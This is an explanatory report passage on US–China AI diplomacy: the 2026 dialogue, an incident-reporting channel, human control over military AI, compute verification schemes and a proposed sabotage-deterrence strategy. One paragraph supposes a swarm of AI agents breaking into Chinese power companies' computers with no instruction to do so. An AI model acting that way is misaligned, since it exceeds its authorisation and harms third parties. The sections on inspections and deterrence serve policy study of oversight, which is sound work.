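A country that is behind may refuse an agreement that would keep it there. In 1946, when only America had the atomic bomb, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but it would have given up its own bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. This history is a reason to doubt that a bigger American lead would make China easier to persuade.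 However, relations had also improved in other ways by 1972, so equality may not be what made agreement possible.

Bessent has led America's talks with China on AI, so he doesn't act as if only winning matters. He reconciles the talks with the goal of winning by choosing measures that don't reduce America's lead. In practice this puts him close to Raimondo, at least for now. They would disagree only if reducing a serious risk meant giving up some of the lead.

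### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no inspections, and outsiders would struggle to check what software is in a nuclear command system. But neither leader had much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war, so they gave up little by agreeing.

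In the spring of 2026, the Trump administration and the Chinese government considered official AI talks, with Bessent leading the American side. In September, Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, where officials discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi approved the idea at their Washington summit that week. The two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical. However, the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), while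 the Chinese statement still called it AI.

The countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, though China's one-page account gave few details (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). A few days later, a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing was willing to continue the AI dialogue (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S*, 2026).

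The incident channel could prevent the kind of mistake Xiao Qian fears, in which one country takes an AI malfunction for an attack. Suppose a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese power companies' computers without anyone telling them to. A quick call from Washington might stop Beijing from retaliating. But American officials would have to admit an embarrassing failure, and Beijing would have to believe them, even though a real attacker would also say it was an accident. Berkowitz reports that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each country would have to tell the other.

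On November 10, Bessent described broader plans, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would be useful even without trust, because each country could try them on its own models. But it wouldn't oblige either country to hold back a model that failed the tests.

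Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called the agreement a major achievement of the trip. It is unclear what they agreed, because he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then said that AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

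Warships already have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a person might react too slowly. A rule that humans must make every military decision would forbid this, while a rule covering only major actions probably wouldn't. A week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

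Trump remained opposed to anything stricter. In Shenzhen he rejected global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Xi can ask for coordination more easily because China is behind and would lose less from a limit on the most advanced AI. His offer would still be worth testing, because a detailed proposal would show whether China would accept inspections.

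The meeting also showed that the countries can cooperate a little while competing hard. The leaders met even though the Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days earlier. Analysts think those restrictions will test the truce between the countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

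### What inspectors would have to check

Everything the two governments have agreed so far would be useful even if one of them cheated a little. But a country that kept to a limit on AI development could fall behind if its rival cheated. Most proposals for checking such a limit focus on compute, because chips and data centres are physical objects and so are easier to track than algorithms, which can be copied onto a memory stick.

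| What to check | Methods that exist | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Manufacturers' sales records, customs checks, software that estimates a chip's location | A full count that includes smuggled chips and those made in China |
| Data centres | Satellite photographs, records of electricity use, visits | A dependable way to find small or disguised sites |
| Large training runs | Company records, outside evaluators in companies that allow them | A tested way to check a rival's runs without learning its secrets |
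| AI research done by AI | Outside evaluators in companies that allow them | Any tested method between rival governments |

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model. It has three steps:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the part of the model it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of how it trained the model, including the data and the code.
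3. Inspectors take the records from a random sample of chips and check them against the developer's account, for example by repeating short stretches of the training.

Random checks can expose a violation even if inspectors check only a small share of a country's chips. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1 percent, for a banned training run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, and each check reliably shows what the chip did, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one used in the run (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the run uses only 1,000 chips, they need to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

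This works only for chips that the inspectors know about. If the 10,000 chips are in an undeclared building, no number of checks elsewhere will find them. The chips would also need hardware or software that their owner couldn't tamper with. No two countries have tried such a system on each other.

American export controls may make it harder to count China's chips. Bessent says China has ordered few H200 chips because it is trying to build its own chip industry. Washington can ask Nvidia how many chips it has sold, but it can't expect a reliable answer from Huawei. If China relied on its own factories, it would be harder to monitor and harder to cut off. But the controls also limit the number of advanced chips in China, so there are fewer to hide.

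Even an accurate count of chips would be an imperfect guide to what a country's AI could do. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, a limit set in 2027 would by 2030 allow models that would have needed eight times as much compute in 2027. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit. A country could also make rapid progress without a single huge training run, by using its chips to run thousands of AI systems that do research. From the outside, this might look the same as answering customers' questions.

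Inspectors who could see enough to tell the difference might also see how the models worked. American companies already accuse Chinese ones of copying them, so they would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors in. Engineers may be able to build devices that check whether a rule is being followed without revealing anything else, but both countries would have to trust the devices. The easiest limits to verify today would therefore be crude ones, such as a ban on new data centres above a certain size.

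### How America and the Soviet Union checked each other's missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows that bitter rivals can verify an agreement. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987, banning all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. They remained free to compete in other weapons, including submarine-launched missiles and bombers.

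Each country gave the other a list of its missiles and where it kept them. Inspectors then visited to check the lists, watched the missiles being destroyed and could return at short notice. Satellites helped them look for anything missing from the lists. A complete ban was also easier to check than a numerical limit, because any banned missile found after the deadline was a violation, however many others there were.

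The inspectors' hardest task was at Votkinsk, a Soviet factory that had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Part of the SS-25 looked very similar to part of the SS-20, so American inspectors stayed at the factory gates for years and X-rayed the containers that came out.

AI inspectors would face this problem almost everywhere. The same chips can run a hospital's software and train a banned model on the same day, and an X-ray can't show which they are doing. Anyone can also copy a model over the internet in hours, whereas a finished missile has to be moved by road or rail. Data centres are the closest equivalent to missile factories, because the largest ones are few, expensive and easy to see from space.

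The politics mattered as much as the technology. Soviet leaders had resisted foreign inspections for decades, until Gorbachev decided that an agreement was worth the intrusion. The inspections ended in 2001, and America withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If countries can't agree limits, they might try to enforce them with threats. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed this with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutually assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed. Under their proposal, rivals would sabotage any country's bid for AI dominance, and the threat of sabotage should deter countries from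 trying.

The sabotage could start with spying and covert attacks that ruin a training run. If those failed, a rival could openly use cyberweapons against a data centre's power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think that countries are already roughly in this position, because a large AI project is easy to damage. They want governments to make the situation more stable by explaining in advance what they would do, and by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

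Hendrycks and colleagues hope that fear of a preventive attack will keep everyone from trying for dominance. Their proposal has an advantage over a treaty, because it doesn't require anyone to sign anything. Katzke and Futerman see the danger of such an attack as a reason not to race.

But a threat to stop a project works only if a rival can see the project in time. Jason Ross Arnold made this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A government may miss a breakthrough because it came from a better algorithm rather than a bigger data centre, or mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance.

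False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that one in 20 large AI projects is a real bid for dominance. A country's spies recognise 90 percent of the real bids, but wrongly raise the alarm about 10 percent of the ordinary projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would identify 45 real bids and raise false alarms about 95 ordinary projects. If the country attacked after every alarm, about two-thirds of its attacks would be on ordinary projects. These numbers are invented, but they show why a country would need very accurate intelligence to act on a rare danger.

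It is also unclear what should count as a bid for dominance. A nuclear attack is hard to confuse with anything else, whereas AI takes over AI research gradually. If the red line is AI helping to build its successors, American companies crossed it in 2026, by Amodei's account. If the line is AI doing all the research itself, a country that waits to see it may act too late. Governments could pick something easier to observe, such as a data centre above a certain size, but then the threat would not stop progress from better algorithms.

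Sabotage could also start the war it is meant to prevent. A cyberattack on a data centre's power supply might black out a nearby hospital. The country under attack wouldn't know whether the blackout was a limited warning or the beginning of an invasion. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on this kind of deterrence. Under mutually assured destruction, both sides hoped never to use their weapons, and each could wait until the other had clearly attacked. Deterrence by sabotage requires a country to strike first, on uncertain evidence, against a rival that may have nuclear weapons.

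An attack might also gain only a few months, because the target could have copies of its models elsewhere. The target would then have a strong reason to hide its next project and protect it better.

Supporters can reply that countries will be able to sabotage each other whether or not anyone calls it a strategy, so they should discuss the rules first. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend more openness and suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's projects without revealing its secrets to people. These measures would reduce the risk of attacking by mistake, but they would require much of the same access and technology as a treaty, so threats of sabotage do not avoid the need for verification.
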